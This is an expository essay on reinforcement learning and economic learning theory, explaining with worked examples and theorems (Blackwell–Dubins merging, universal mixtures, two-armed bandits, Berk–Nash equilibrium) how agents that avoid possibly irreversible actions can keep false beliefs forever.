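# When learning agents never test, and so never revise, their beliefs about catastrophe

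## How a learner can stay wrong without ever being contradicted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Such an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Usually it can learn about other actions by trying them later. But if it believes that an action would cause irreversible damage, it has good reason never to take that action, and so it never sees the evidence that could show the belief to be false. The same problem arises for any decision maker who gathers evidence by acting, and economists and AI theorists discovered it independently.

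### The agent and its evidence

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the general framework. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a slot machine, a video game or, for a robot, the physical world. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur.

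The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a set of candidate environments and a prior, which gives each candidate a probability. As the history grows, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the actions so far, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because this calculation uses only the results of actions the agent took, a candidate's predictions about other actions cannot raise or lower its probability.

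To compare policies the agent needs one number for a whole stream of rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much each step counts relative to the step before it, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, scale by the factor 1 − γ:

V = (1 − γ) × the expectation of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

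With this scaling, the value of a constant reward equals the reward itself, so 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6 for any γ. An agent is Bayes-optimal if its policy maximises V under its own prior. That maximum already includes the benefit of anything the agent might learn by experimenting, so a Bayes-optimal agent that doesn't experiment has still taken the value of information into account. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one for the true environment. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes.

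### One action that may be a trap

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. Action B gives 0.9 at every step if it is harmless. If B is a trap, using it once leaves the agent in a state where every action gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability p to B being a trap.

Staying with A is worth 0.6. Trying B is worth 0.9 with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so the agent tries B if

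0.9(1 − p) > 0.6, that is, if p < 1/3.

The discount factor no longer appears in the condition, so an agent that looks ten steps ahead and one that looks ten million steps ahead have the same threshold for trying B. As long as the agent uses A, the reward is 0.6 with certainty under both candidates, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each by 1 and p does not change. An agent that rejects B at the first step will therefore still reject it at the millionth.

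Now let the harm be reversible. A bad trial of B costs one step at 0, after which the agent goes back to A. The bad case is then worth 0.6γ, since the stream of 0.6 merely starts one step late, and the agent tries B if

0.9(1 − p) + 0.6γp > 0.6, that is, if p < 1/(3 − 2γ).

For γ = 0.99 this gives 1/1.02, or about 0.98. The agent will test an action that it considers almost certain to be bad.

| Discount factor γ | Agent tries B if p is below (permanent harm) | Agent tries B if p is below (harm lasts one step) |
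|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 0.99 | 0.333 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.998 |

The difference comes from how long the gain and loss last. If B is harmless, the agent gains 0.3 at every step from then on, which is worth 0.3. A reversible mistake loses 0.6 once, which at γ = 0.99 is worth only 0.006, so the possible gain is fifty times the possible loss. A permanent mistake loses 0.6 at every step from then on. The gain and loss then last equally long, and greater patience increases both in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the agent more willing to experiment. When the harm is permanent, even the most patient agent is exactly as unwilling to experiment as an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the next reward and also has a threshold of 1/3.

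Harm of intermediate length behaves like the reversible case if the agent is patient enough. If a bad trial leaves the agent at 0 for n steps, the loss is 0.6(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99 and n = 69, the threshold is about one half. For any fixed n it rises towards 1 as γ does, and it stays at 1/3 only if the harm is permanent.

Most reinforcement learning theory concerns settings where the agent can recover from its mistakes. A common assumption is ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so "every mistake can be recovered from" (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) finds that most known regret guarantees either assume there are no traps or divide time into episodes, often with a reset after each. Optimism under uncertainty, a popular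 rule of thumb, has the agent favour actions it knows little about. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) points out that this rule assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. That assumption is fair in the right-hand column of the table, but relying on it in the middle column is ruinous.

A cleverer learning rule would not remove the need for a prior. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Kosoy's version has two environments that are identical except that the safe and fatal actions are swapped, and any algorithm without further knowledge does badly in at least one of them. In the A/B example, an agent that never tries B loses 0.3 if B is harmless, and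 an agent that tries it loses 0.6 if B is a trap. Choosing at random spreads the loss across the two environments but does not remove it. The best mixture tries B with probability 1/3 and loses 0.2 on average in either environment, however patient the agent is.

### Two errors with different fates

An agent can be wrong about B in two ways. It can believe B is catastrophic when B is harmless (a false alarm), or believe B is harmless when B is catastrophic (a false reassurance).

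Suppose B is harmless and p = 0.95. The agent uses A forever, so p stays at 0.95, and the agent forgoes 0.3 at every step without observing anything that reveals the loss. Now suppose B is a trap and p = 0.05. The agent tries B, receives 0, and p jumps to 1. Its belief is now accurate, but too late to be of any use.

After the first step, every agent that used B knows the truth about it, and every agent that did not still has its prior, so only agents that avoided B can still be wrong about it. Psychologists and economists call a milder form of this the hot stove effect. Learners keep sampling options they overrate, which corrects the error, but avoid options they underrate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners can underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after a poor first impression. In one example, the true average payoff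 is 0, and a learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but most of these learners still underestimate the option if a good first impression leads to a larger sample (Denrell proves this for normal distributions). In Denrell's setting, the bias of simple averages fades as samples accumulate, but an agent that avoids B altogether gets no more samples, so any error in its prior remains.

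The immediate jump from p = 0.05 to p = 1 assumes a trap that always springs at the first use. Suppose instead that the trap has a 1% chance of springing at each use, and that the agent begins with p = 0.2. Each uneventful use is mild evidence of safety, so after a hundred of them p has fallen to about 0.08. An agent facing a real trap can therefore grow more confident that it is safe until the trap springs.

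In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in a simulation with this feature. Their agents choose between two slot-machine arms that pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes also returns −1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior of 99% suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. With a prior of 1%, the same agent suffered one in 65% of runs, and its median regret rose from 9.6 to 609.6. To measure the opposite error, they used an agent that does not assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. When only 1% of worlds were risky, this agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had catastrophes in 1.5% of runs and a median regret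 of 0.4. The arms differ by an average of 0.4 per pull, so a hundred pulls of the worse arm produce a regret of 40.

How much worse false reassurance looks than needless caution depends on the −1,000 penalty, which the designers chose. The penalty is a very large loss rather than a true trap, since the agent keeps playing afterwards. But false reassurance leads to disasters that anyone can count, while needless caution shows up only in comparison with a better policy. An agent that has never followed the better policy cannot make that comparison from its own experience.

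### What "unfalsifiable" means here

The belief "B is a trap" is falsifiable in the ordinary sense, meaning that some possible observation could contradict it. It implies a reward of 0 at the first use of B and at every step afterwards, so a single reward of 0.9 at any of those steps would refute it. But this agent's policy never tests the belief.

The environment with the trap and the environment without it give the same probability to every history in which the agent uses only A. They are identical on-policy, when the agent keeps to its policy, and differ only off-policy, when it acts otherwise, so no amount of on-policy evidence can distinguish them. The agent can still learn the value of the policy it follows. Theorems on merging, the convergence of predictions as evidence accumulates, guarantee this under suitable conditions, but Leike notes that the guarantee does not extend to actions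 the agent does not take.

Whether a belief is unfalsifiable in this sense depends on the agent's policy. If an agent with the same p used B once in every thousand steps regardless, the belief would be falsifiable again, but the agent would have to use B even when it expects B to be worse. In the A/B example, the agent avoids B because p is above 1/3, and avoiding B keeps p above 1/3. This is lock-in, a false belief that lasts forever because the agent's policy never produces evidence against it.

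Two features of the example keep the agent from ever trying B. First, A keeps giving a high reward. If that reward fell to some lower amount a, the agent would try B as soon as a dropped below 0.9(1 − p). That threshold is 0.45 at p = 0.5, but only 0.009 at p = 0.99. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses this effect in its *dogmatic* priors, which keep an agent from taking a single exploratory action. Second, the agent can learn about B only by using it. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) models a buyer who can pay for information about an unfamiliar product before choosing it. When reversing the choice costs more, the buyer is more likely to settle for the familiar product, much as the agent stays with A. But the buyer also investigates more before the first decision, which the agent cannot do with only A and B available.

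### Refusing to test, and being wrong

An agent can be right to leave a belief of this kind untested. Take a thousand agents with p = 0.4, and suppose that the number is correct, so B is a trap for 400 of them and harmless for 600. If they all stay with A, each gets 0.6. If they all try B, they average 0.54. Refusing B is the better policy, even though each agent thinks B is probably harmless and most of them would have gained by trying it. Agents that follow this policy never find out which group they were in.

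Cohen and two colleagues give a more everyday example. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous. His refusal to jump was reasonable and his belief was presumably correct, but the question stayed open.

An agent can also have a mistaken belief, which is a separate matter. Suppose B is harmless, but p is 0.95 because someone built the agent with a bad prior. By the agent's own probabilities, trying B is worth 0.045 and A is worth 0.6, so it is right to refuse B even though it is badly wrong about B. Urging this agent to be more rational would change nothing, because it already maximises expected value and its error is in the 0.95. Correcting that number might not change what the agent does either. If the evidence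 really supported a probability of 0.5, the corrected agent would still choose A.

A worked example from Cohen and colleagues shows that the combination does not even require a trap. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to its always giving 0 and 1/4 to its giving 1 from the start. With γ = 0.9, a trial at the outset is worth 0.5875, better than 0.5, so the agent should experiment early. But suppose a trial at step 100 fails. The probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. If the action starts to give 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out, although one more failed trial would have meant losing only a single step's reward. Irreversible harm does lower the amount of suspicion that lock-in requires,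 from a probability of 0.98 to one of 1/3 in the A/B example with γ = 0.99.

An observer who has only the agent's history cannot tell whether its p is a well-founded 0.4 or a baseless 0.95, because in both cases the agent takes action A and receives a reward of 0.6 at every step.

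## From 1962: what theorems on converging beliefs guarantee

An agent can start with a baseless 0.95 probability that "B is a trap", satisfy every condition of the theorems on converging beliefs, get everything they guarantee, and still keep its 0.95 forever. These theorems make precise the standard Bayesian reply to worries about a bad prior, that enough evidence will wash it out. They are stronger than one might expect, and they also apply to agents that act.

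### Identifying the truth

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first of these results in 1949. A learner watches a stream of observations from a process with an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Doob assumed that different parameter values produce different distributions of observations, a condition statisticians call identifiability. The learner's posterior then concentrates around the true value with probability 1, unless the true value lies in an exceptional set to which the prior gives probability zero.

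That exceptional set can be enormous. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a learner whose prior puts all its weight on the value 0. If the true value is anything else, the learner never finds out, yet the theorem still holds because every other value has prior probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) defends the theorem on the grounds that, for many models, a statistician can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions then have a total volume of zero. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, but a frequentist needs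 more and so has fewer priors to choose from.

Identifiability fails in the A/B example because the agent's two candidate environments produce the same observations for as long as it uses A. The agent gives both environments a positive probability, so the exceptional set is empty and is not the cause of the problem.

### Predicting without identifying

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked whether a learner's predictions converge, which a learner can achieve without working out which process it faces. Write μ for the process that generates the observations and ξ for the learner's beliefs about the whole sequence. After n observations, μ and ξ each give a probability to every event E that concerns the rest of the sequence. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement over any such event:

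d_n = sup over E of | μ(E given the first n observations) − ξ(E given the first n observations) |

It is 0 if the two agree about everything, and 1 if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

The theorem's one condition is that the process μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, meaning that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Loosely, the learner has ruled out nothing that can happen. Blackwell and Dubins proved that under this condition d_n → 0 almost surely, meaning the sequences on which convergence fails have total probability zero under μ.

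This is a strong guarantee, because E can be any event in the infinite future and the learner has only a finite record. Leike illustrates it with the claim that all ravens are black. No one can inspect every raven, but if the claim is true and the condition holds, the probability the learner assigns to it tends to 1.

The proof, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* (an online economics lecture) presents it, follows the likelihood ratio

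Z_n = μ(first n observations) / ξ(first n observations).

By the learner's own probabilities, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value. Sequences with that property are called martingales, and a martingale that cannot go below zero settles down to a limit, here Z. Absolute continuity ensures that Z carries all the information needed to turn ξ into μ. It then follows that

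d_n = (expectation under ξ of |Z − Z_n|, given the first n observations) / 2Z_n.

As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero. The denominator approaches a positive number with μ-probability 1, so d_n goes to zero. Intuitively, two forecasts of the future can differ only if some future observation would favour one over the other, and once the ratio has settled, almost no such observations are left to come.

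QuantEcon also gives an example where the condition fails. One forecaster is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time. Their forecasts for the next flip always differ by 0.45. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future is always 1, because a long-run frequency of 75% is certain for one and has probability zero for the other. Both give every finite run of flips a positive probability, so that alone does not guarantee that forecasts converge.

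More surprisingly, a learner who spreads belief smoothly over all possible biases of a coin also fails to merge with the truth. This learner gives probability zero to any exact value, such as 0.65. If the true bias is 0.65, the learner's forecasts for the next flip converge to 0.65, but the distance between its beliefs about the whole future and the true probabilities stays at 1. Two such learners with different smooth priors do merge with each other, but slowly. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins for one learner who initially expected 11% heads and another who expected 89%. The average distance between their beliefs was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000.

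### A prior that covers every computable environment

A learner can meet the condition by giving the true process itself some positive weight. A universal mixture does this for all computable environments at once. It is the weighted average

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h),

where h is a history, ν runs over all computable environments, and every weight w(ν) is positive. There are only as many computable environments as there are programs, and one can list all programs, so the weights can all be positive and still sum to 1. A common choice makes w(ν) proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

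If the true environment μ is computable, it is one of the terms in the sum. None of the other terms is negative, so

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) μ(h) for every history h.

Any event with probability zero under ξ therefore has probability zero under μ, which means that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who brought these ideas into the theory of repeated games, called the inequality a grain of truth. Leike defends the restriction to computable environments by arguing that current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not. The mixture is not computable, so it serves as an ideal against which to compare practical learners.

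The same inequality limits how much the learner can lose by predicting badly. Charge a forecaster −ln q whenever something happens to which it had given probability q. The learner's total charge, minus the charge of a forecaster who knows μ, is ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)), and by the inequality this is at most

−ln w(μ).

The limit applies to the whole infinite future. It is 6.9 if the true environment has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and 20.7 if the weight is one in a billion.

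Leike applies this to an environment with no randomness and a learner that always guesses the symbol it considers most likely. Each time it guesses wrong, it had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) at least halves. The ratio can never fall below w(μ), so with a weight of 1/1000 the learner can make at most nine wrong guesses. In random environments, bad luck can keep the learner guessing wrong forever, but its probabilities still become accurate. With the same weight, Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures of error, implies that its forecast for the next observation is off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 346 steps in expectation.

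### From observers to agents

An agent's actions influence what it observes, but for a fixed policy π, the policy and the environment together determine the probability of every history. Cohen and colleagues imagine an outside observer who knows the agent's policy but not its environment. Given the history so far, the probability that π gives each action is the same whichever environment is the true one, so the policy cancels out of Bayes' rule and the observer's posterior is the same as the agent's. The observer is only predicting a sequence, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies.

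From predictions to values is a short step. The value of a policy is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions are at a total variation distance of 0.02, their estimates of the value differ by at most 0.02. Write V_ξ(π) for the value that the agent expects from π, given the history so far, and V_μ(π) for the value that π really has. If the agent follows π, then

V_ξ(π) − V_μ(π) → 0 almost surely.

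This is on-policy value convergence. Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal agent AIXI, proved in 2005 that the gap shrinks on average, and Leike strengthened this to almost sure convergence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates on-policy convergence for universal mixtures. The result holds for any policy. Leike also proves that an agent with a bounded planning horizon does not need full merging, only forecasts of the next stretch of history that become accurate. Even the coin learner with the smooth prior achieves this.

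So the agent learns what its own policy π is worth, but that policy may be far from the best one. Suppose another policy π′ is better than π by some fixed margin, but a Bayes-optimal agent keeps following π. The agent must expect no more from π′ than from π, and its estimate for π is correct in the long run. It therefore underestimates π′, just as an agent with a false alarm underestimates B.

### Ten thousand steps of A

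An agent can learn about A while learning nothing about B. Suppose A now gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent considers 0.5 and 0.6 equally likely values for that probability, and the true value is 0.6. B works as before and is in fact harmless, but the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to B being a trap. It treats the two questions as independent, so it has four candidate environments. A is worth at least 0.5 in all of them, and the agent estimates that trying B is worth only 0.045, so it uses A for 10,000 steps.

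Suppose A pays out 6,000 times in 10,000 tries. This record is about 10⁸⁷ times as probable if A's payout probability is 0.6 as if it is 0.5, so the agent is now practically certain of 0.6.

Next, compare two candidates that both put A's payout probability at 0.6, one with a trap and one without. At every step both gave the observed reward the same probability, so the likelihood ratio for the whole record is the product of 10,000 ones, which is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

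posterior odds of a trap = (0.95 / 0.05) × 1 = 19 to 1.

| | Agent's estimate at the start | Agent's estimate after 10,000 steps of A | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A pays out | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Value of always using A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability that B is a trap | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Value of switching to B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.90 |

The agent's predictions have merged with the true environment, as the theorem guarantees, but they have merged equally well with the environment in which B is a trap. On-policy, the total variation distance between these two environments was 0 before the first step, so the agent could never distinguish them from its observations. Unlike "All ravens are black", which is a claim about the sequence the learner observes, "B is a trap" is a claim about a sequence this agent will not observe, so it is not among the events E that the theorem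 covers.

The limit on prediction loss doesn't help either. The true environment has a prior weight of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the agent can lose at most −ln 0.025, or 3.69, over its lifetime. It loses 0.69 in learning about A. It would lose the remaining 3.00 the first time it used B, when it would observe a reward to which it had assigned probability 0.05. Because it never uses B, it never incurs that loss or learns about B. An excellent prediction record is therefore no sign that an agent is right about the actions it avoids.

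The result depends on the agent treating the two questions as independent. If it had believed that traps are rarer in environments where A gives reward more often, its evidence about A would have lowered its probability for a trap. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 only between environments that behave identically under the agent's policy. A universal mixture contains many of these, because any environment's program can be changed only in what follows an action the policy never takes. The dogmatic priors of 2015 put heavy weight on such environments, and an agent with such a prior still learns the value of its own policy.

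### What the theorems take for granted

Absolute continuity is a demanding condition, but *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that it is essentially necessary. If a learner gives every finite history a positive probability and its predictions merge with the truth, the condition must hold. No learner can meet it for every conceivable process. Leike describes a construction by Shane Legg in which the next symbol is always one the learner considers no more likely than the alternative. The learner therefore never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half, even though the sequence contains no randomness. A universal mixture makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence, so a sequence constructed this way against it must be uncomputable.

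Pomatto and colleagues also find that the theorem can fail for people who are rational by the standards of Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of Bayesian decision theory. Those axioms allow probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many alternatives but not over infinitely many. Two such opinions can agree on the probability of every finite history and still differ about the infinite future. The data then support both equally, so someone who starts with a mixture of the two never merges with either. This person is a passive observer who sees everything there is to see, but gets stuck for much the same reason as the agent that only uses A.

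Another objection concerns the phrase "with μ-probability 1". If μ is the actual law of the process, the theorem describes what will happen. But Blackwell and Dubins were Bayesians, and a Bayesian may read μ as one person's opinion. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2024) argues that, on this reading, the theorem establishes only that this person believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. Vovk adds that a tiny mismatch can make the theorem inapplicable. For example, two forecasters might agree about everything except two events, with the first giving them probabilities of one in a million and zero, and the second giving them zero and one in a million. Neither opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the theorem does not apply.

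Vovk's alternative is a betting game. Two forecasters announce probabilities for the infinite future, and a player called Sceptic bets against each of them at the corresponding odds. Sceptic starts with one unit of play money per forecaster and never goes into debt. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or Sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster. The result requires no absolute continuity and no assumption about a true process. Like the original, it gives no rate of convergence, which Vovk regards as a big disadvantage.

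The game does not change the belief about B. If one forecaster believes B is a trap and the other believes it is harmless, Sceptic could win money from the first forecaster only by betting on the reward that follows B, and that bet pays nothing until the agent uses B.

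## From 1974: learners who choose their own evidence

In the A/B example, the agent never tries B because it fears a trap. Economists found that a learner can hold a false belief forever without this fear, even if it starts with an open mind and experiments optimally. Their standard model is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms whose payout rates the player does not know. Each pull earns money and gives information, but only about the arm pulled. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the model to a monopolist who does not know how many customers will buy at each price. Each price is an arm, and a seller who experiments optimally can settle forever on the worse price.

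### A good price that starts badly

For example, a seller serves one customer per period. At £5 every customer buys. At £10 a customer buys with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The high price therefore earns £7.50 per customer on average in the good case and £2.50 in the bad case.

A sale at £10 is three times as likely if the price is good, and a refusal is three times as likely if it is bad. So each sale triples the odds that the price is good, and each refusal divides them by three. The total change in the odds depends only on the difference between the number of refusals and the number of sales.

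The seller has to decide when to give up. Consider the plan of charging £10 until refusals have gained one more on sales, and then returning to £5. Let T be the number of customers this takes, and L the expected value of γ^T. If the price is good, L solves

L = γ(1/4 + (3/4)L²),

because the first customer either refuses, which ends the trial, or buys, after which refusals have to catch up twice. With γ = 0.9, L is 0.277. If the price is bad, the probabilities swap places and L is 0.830. While the trial lasts, the seller gains an average of £2.50 per period if the price is good and loses £2.50 if it is bad, so the trial is worthwhile if

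(odds that the price is good) × (1 − 0.277) > 1 − 0.830.

This requires odds above 0.235, or a probability above 0.19. Longer trials need higher odds to be worthwhile, so the optimal policy also stops at this threshold.

The seller starts with a probability of 0.5 that the £10 price is good. When refusals outnumber purchases by one, the probability falls to 0.25 and the seller keeps charging £10. When they outnumber purchases by two, it falls to 0.10 and the seller returns permanently to £5. If the £10 price is good, the chance that refusals ever get two ahead is (1/3)² = 1/9, so one in nine such sellers abandons it and earns £5 per customer forever instead of an average of £7.50.

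No one in this story has made a mistake. Of all the sellers who give up, one in ten is wrong, just as their own probabilities imply. More patient sellers are wrong less often:

| Discount factor γ | Seller gives up if the probability of a good price is below | Lead of refusals at which this happens | Chance of abandoning a good price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 11% |
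| 0.99 | 0.028 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 6 | 0.14% |

The chance falls quickly but never reaches zero, because for any γ below 1, a long enough run of bad luck will make the optimal seller stop.

The customers here do not care what the seller learns. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* considers buyers who do care and may turn down a good offer to influence later prices. The seller then often does best by setting prices from which it learns nothing useful.

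### Prices that cannot tell two theories apart

With only two prices available, a trial of £10 always puts a substantial sum at risk. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed that even a seller who can charge any price may find no experiment cheap enough to be worth running. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) explains how this happens. The seller considers two demand curves possible, and they cross at one price. Customers buy equally often at that price under both curves, so sales there don't help the seller tell which curve is right. If that price also looks best under some belief about the curves, the seller can get stuck there.

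For example, suppose a seller has two theories of demand, and half of all customers buy at £10 under both. Each extra pound reduces the probability of a sale by 7.5 percentage points under the "steep" theory and 2.5 points under the "flat" theory. The best price is £8.33 if demand is steep and £15 if it is flat. A seller who considers only the next customer, and gives the steep theory a probability of 0.6, charges £9.55. At that price, 53.4% of customers buy under the steep theory and 51.1% under the flat theory, so one refusal lowers the probability of the steep theory only from 0.600 to 0.589.

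As the probability falls towards 0.5, the price rises towards £10 and each customer's decision reveals less. The seller would charge more than £10 only if the probability fell below 0.5, but no refusal ever lowers it that far. If demand is really flat, the seller never finds out. The price approaches £10, which earns £5 per customer, when £15 would earn £5.63.

The seller can foresee this. Its probability for the steep theory must end up at either 0.5, where learning stops, or 1. Under its current beliefs, the expected final value equals the present value of 0.6, so it must assign a probability of 0.8 to never learning which theory is true.

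This seller is short-sighted, but McLennan proved that the barrier can remain when the seller also values future profits. Loertscher and McLennan found a second mechanism, which works without a barrier and with any finite number of theories. Near the uninformative action, experiments become weaker as the belief gets closer to the critical point, so a belief that moves closer by chance then changes more slowly, while one that moves away changes faster. Moving closer has the stronger effect, much as a 50% loss outweighs a 50% gain, so beliefs can be drawn to the critical point. They proved that such traps exist for sufficiently small positive discount factors.

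If the seller is very patient (γ close to 1), charging almost exactly the uninformative price of £10 is generally a poor choice, because a somewhat different price would soon settle a question worth a lot of money. The optimal price then jumps from one side of £10 to the other as the belief changes. Loertscher and McLennan also expect actions that reveal nothing to be unusual unless each observation has only two possible results, such as a sale or a refusal.

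Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the general problem of an agent that can give up present reward for information. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some problems but not in others. When beliefs converge to something other than the truth, the agent expects to learn nothing more from its experiments, so it must be choosing whatever looks best for immediate reward.

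### When an experiment changes the agent's situation

All these sellers can return to an old price after a failed trial. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) shows why this matters so much. It calls a problem static if today's action affects tomorrow only through what the agent learns. In a static problem, the value of experimentation can't be negative. The value of the future is a convex function of the agent's belief alone. An agent whose belief will move from 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, expects to do at least as well as one whose belief stays at 0.5, since it could always ignore what it learned. A Bayesian also expects its belief to stay the same on average. Together, these facts mean that a trial never makes the future look worse on average, so the agent can lose only immediate reward by trying.

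In a Markov decision process, actions also change a state, such as the agent's wealth, location or health. Esponda and Pouzo compare an agent that will update its beliefs after an action with one that evaluates the same action as if its beliefs were fixed. They show that the updating agent can value the action less, so the value of experimentation can be negative.

Suppose a one-way voyage leads to either a northern or a southern island. Under one theory, ships always land in the north and only the southern island is habitable. Under the other, ships always land in the south and only the northern island is habitable. A traveller considers the theories equally likely. If she evaluated the voyage with fixed beliefs, she would give whichever island she reached an even chance of being habitable. But she can infer from where she lands which theory is true, and under both theories the island she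 reaches is uninhabitable. Once she takes this into account, she values the voyage at nothing.

Irreversible harm removes the guarantee that a trial never worsens the future on average. Suppose the agent in the A/B example has p = 0.95. Using B once would settle the question, but in 95 cases out of 100 the agent would learn the answer in a state where every action gives 0, so it couldn't use what it had learned.

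Esponda and Pouzo address their own problem by considering only steady states with "exhaustive learning", in which the agent believes it has nothing left to learn from the policy it follows. The agent that always uses A meets this requirement because it expects its probability for a trap to stay at 0.95 forever. They note that beliefs can still be wrong in such a state because the agent does not experiment.

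### A correct model that yields a wrong slope

The same two economists, Esponda and Pouzo (2016), gave such resting points a general name in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's action is best given its belief, and its belief fits the data from that action at least as well as any other belief it considers possible. The economists designed the concept for agents whose models leave out the truth. But an agent whose model includes the truth can also be in such an equilibrium while holding a false belief about actions it doesn't take. This is a case of self-confirming equilibrium, which game theorists had studied since the 1990s. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also proved that agents can converge to any given equilibrium, but only for agents who make small mistakes that disappear over time.

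Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, take up one of the simplest learning problems there is. In each period an agent chooses a number x from some range and observes

y = α + βx + noise.

In one of their examples, x is a firm's advertising effort and y its sales. The agent knows that y is a linear function of x plus normal noise with variance 1. It does not know the intercept α or the slope β, but it has a normal prior over them that rules out no values, and it updates that prior correctly. Its current estimates are written a and b. The agent could learn both α and β by trying any two different values of x often enough.

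An agent that always chooses the same x learns the average outcome there but cannot tell a high intercept with a low slope from the reverse. To learn the slope it has to vary x. Let A be the effective number of observations so far, counting the information in the prior, let x̄ be the average of past choices, and let V be the precision of the slope estimate, meaning 1 divided by its variance. After the next choice x,

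new V = V + (A/(A + 1)) × (x − x̄)².

Choosing the past average adds nothing to V. With A = 99 and an average of 10, a choice of 12 adds 3.96, while a choice of 10.1 adds only 0.0099. Kaji and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent learns α and β completely if V grows without limit. Otherwise its slope estimate converges to a wrong value.

Whether V keeps growing depends on the rule by which the agent turns its beliefs into a choice of x. Let h(a, b) be the choice the rule would make if the agent were certain of the values a and b, and let h_a and h_b be the rates at which that choice changes with a and with b. The theorem needs two conditions. The rule must be smooth near certainty, so that small changes in belief produce small changes in x. It must also satisfy the transversality condition

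h_b ≠ h × h_a.

Transversality means that the agent changes its choice of x when its beliefs change in a way that its present data cannot reveal. In such a change, b rises by a small amount and a falls by x times that amount, so the predicted outcome at the current x stays the same. An advertiser with campaign costs of x²/2 that maximises its expected profit in each period chooses x = b, so h_a = 0 and h_b = 1, and the condition holds.

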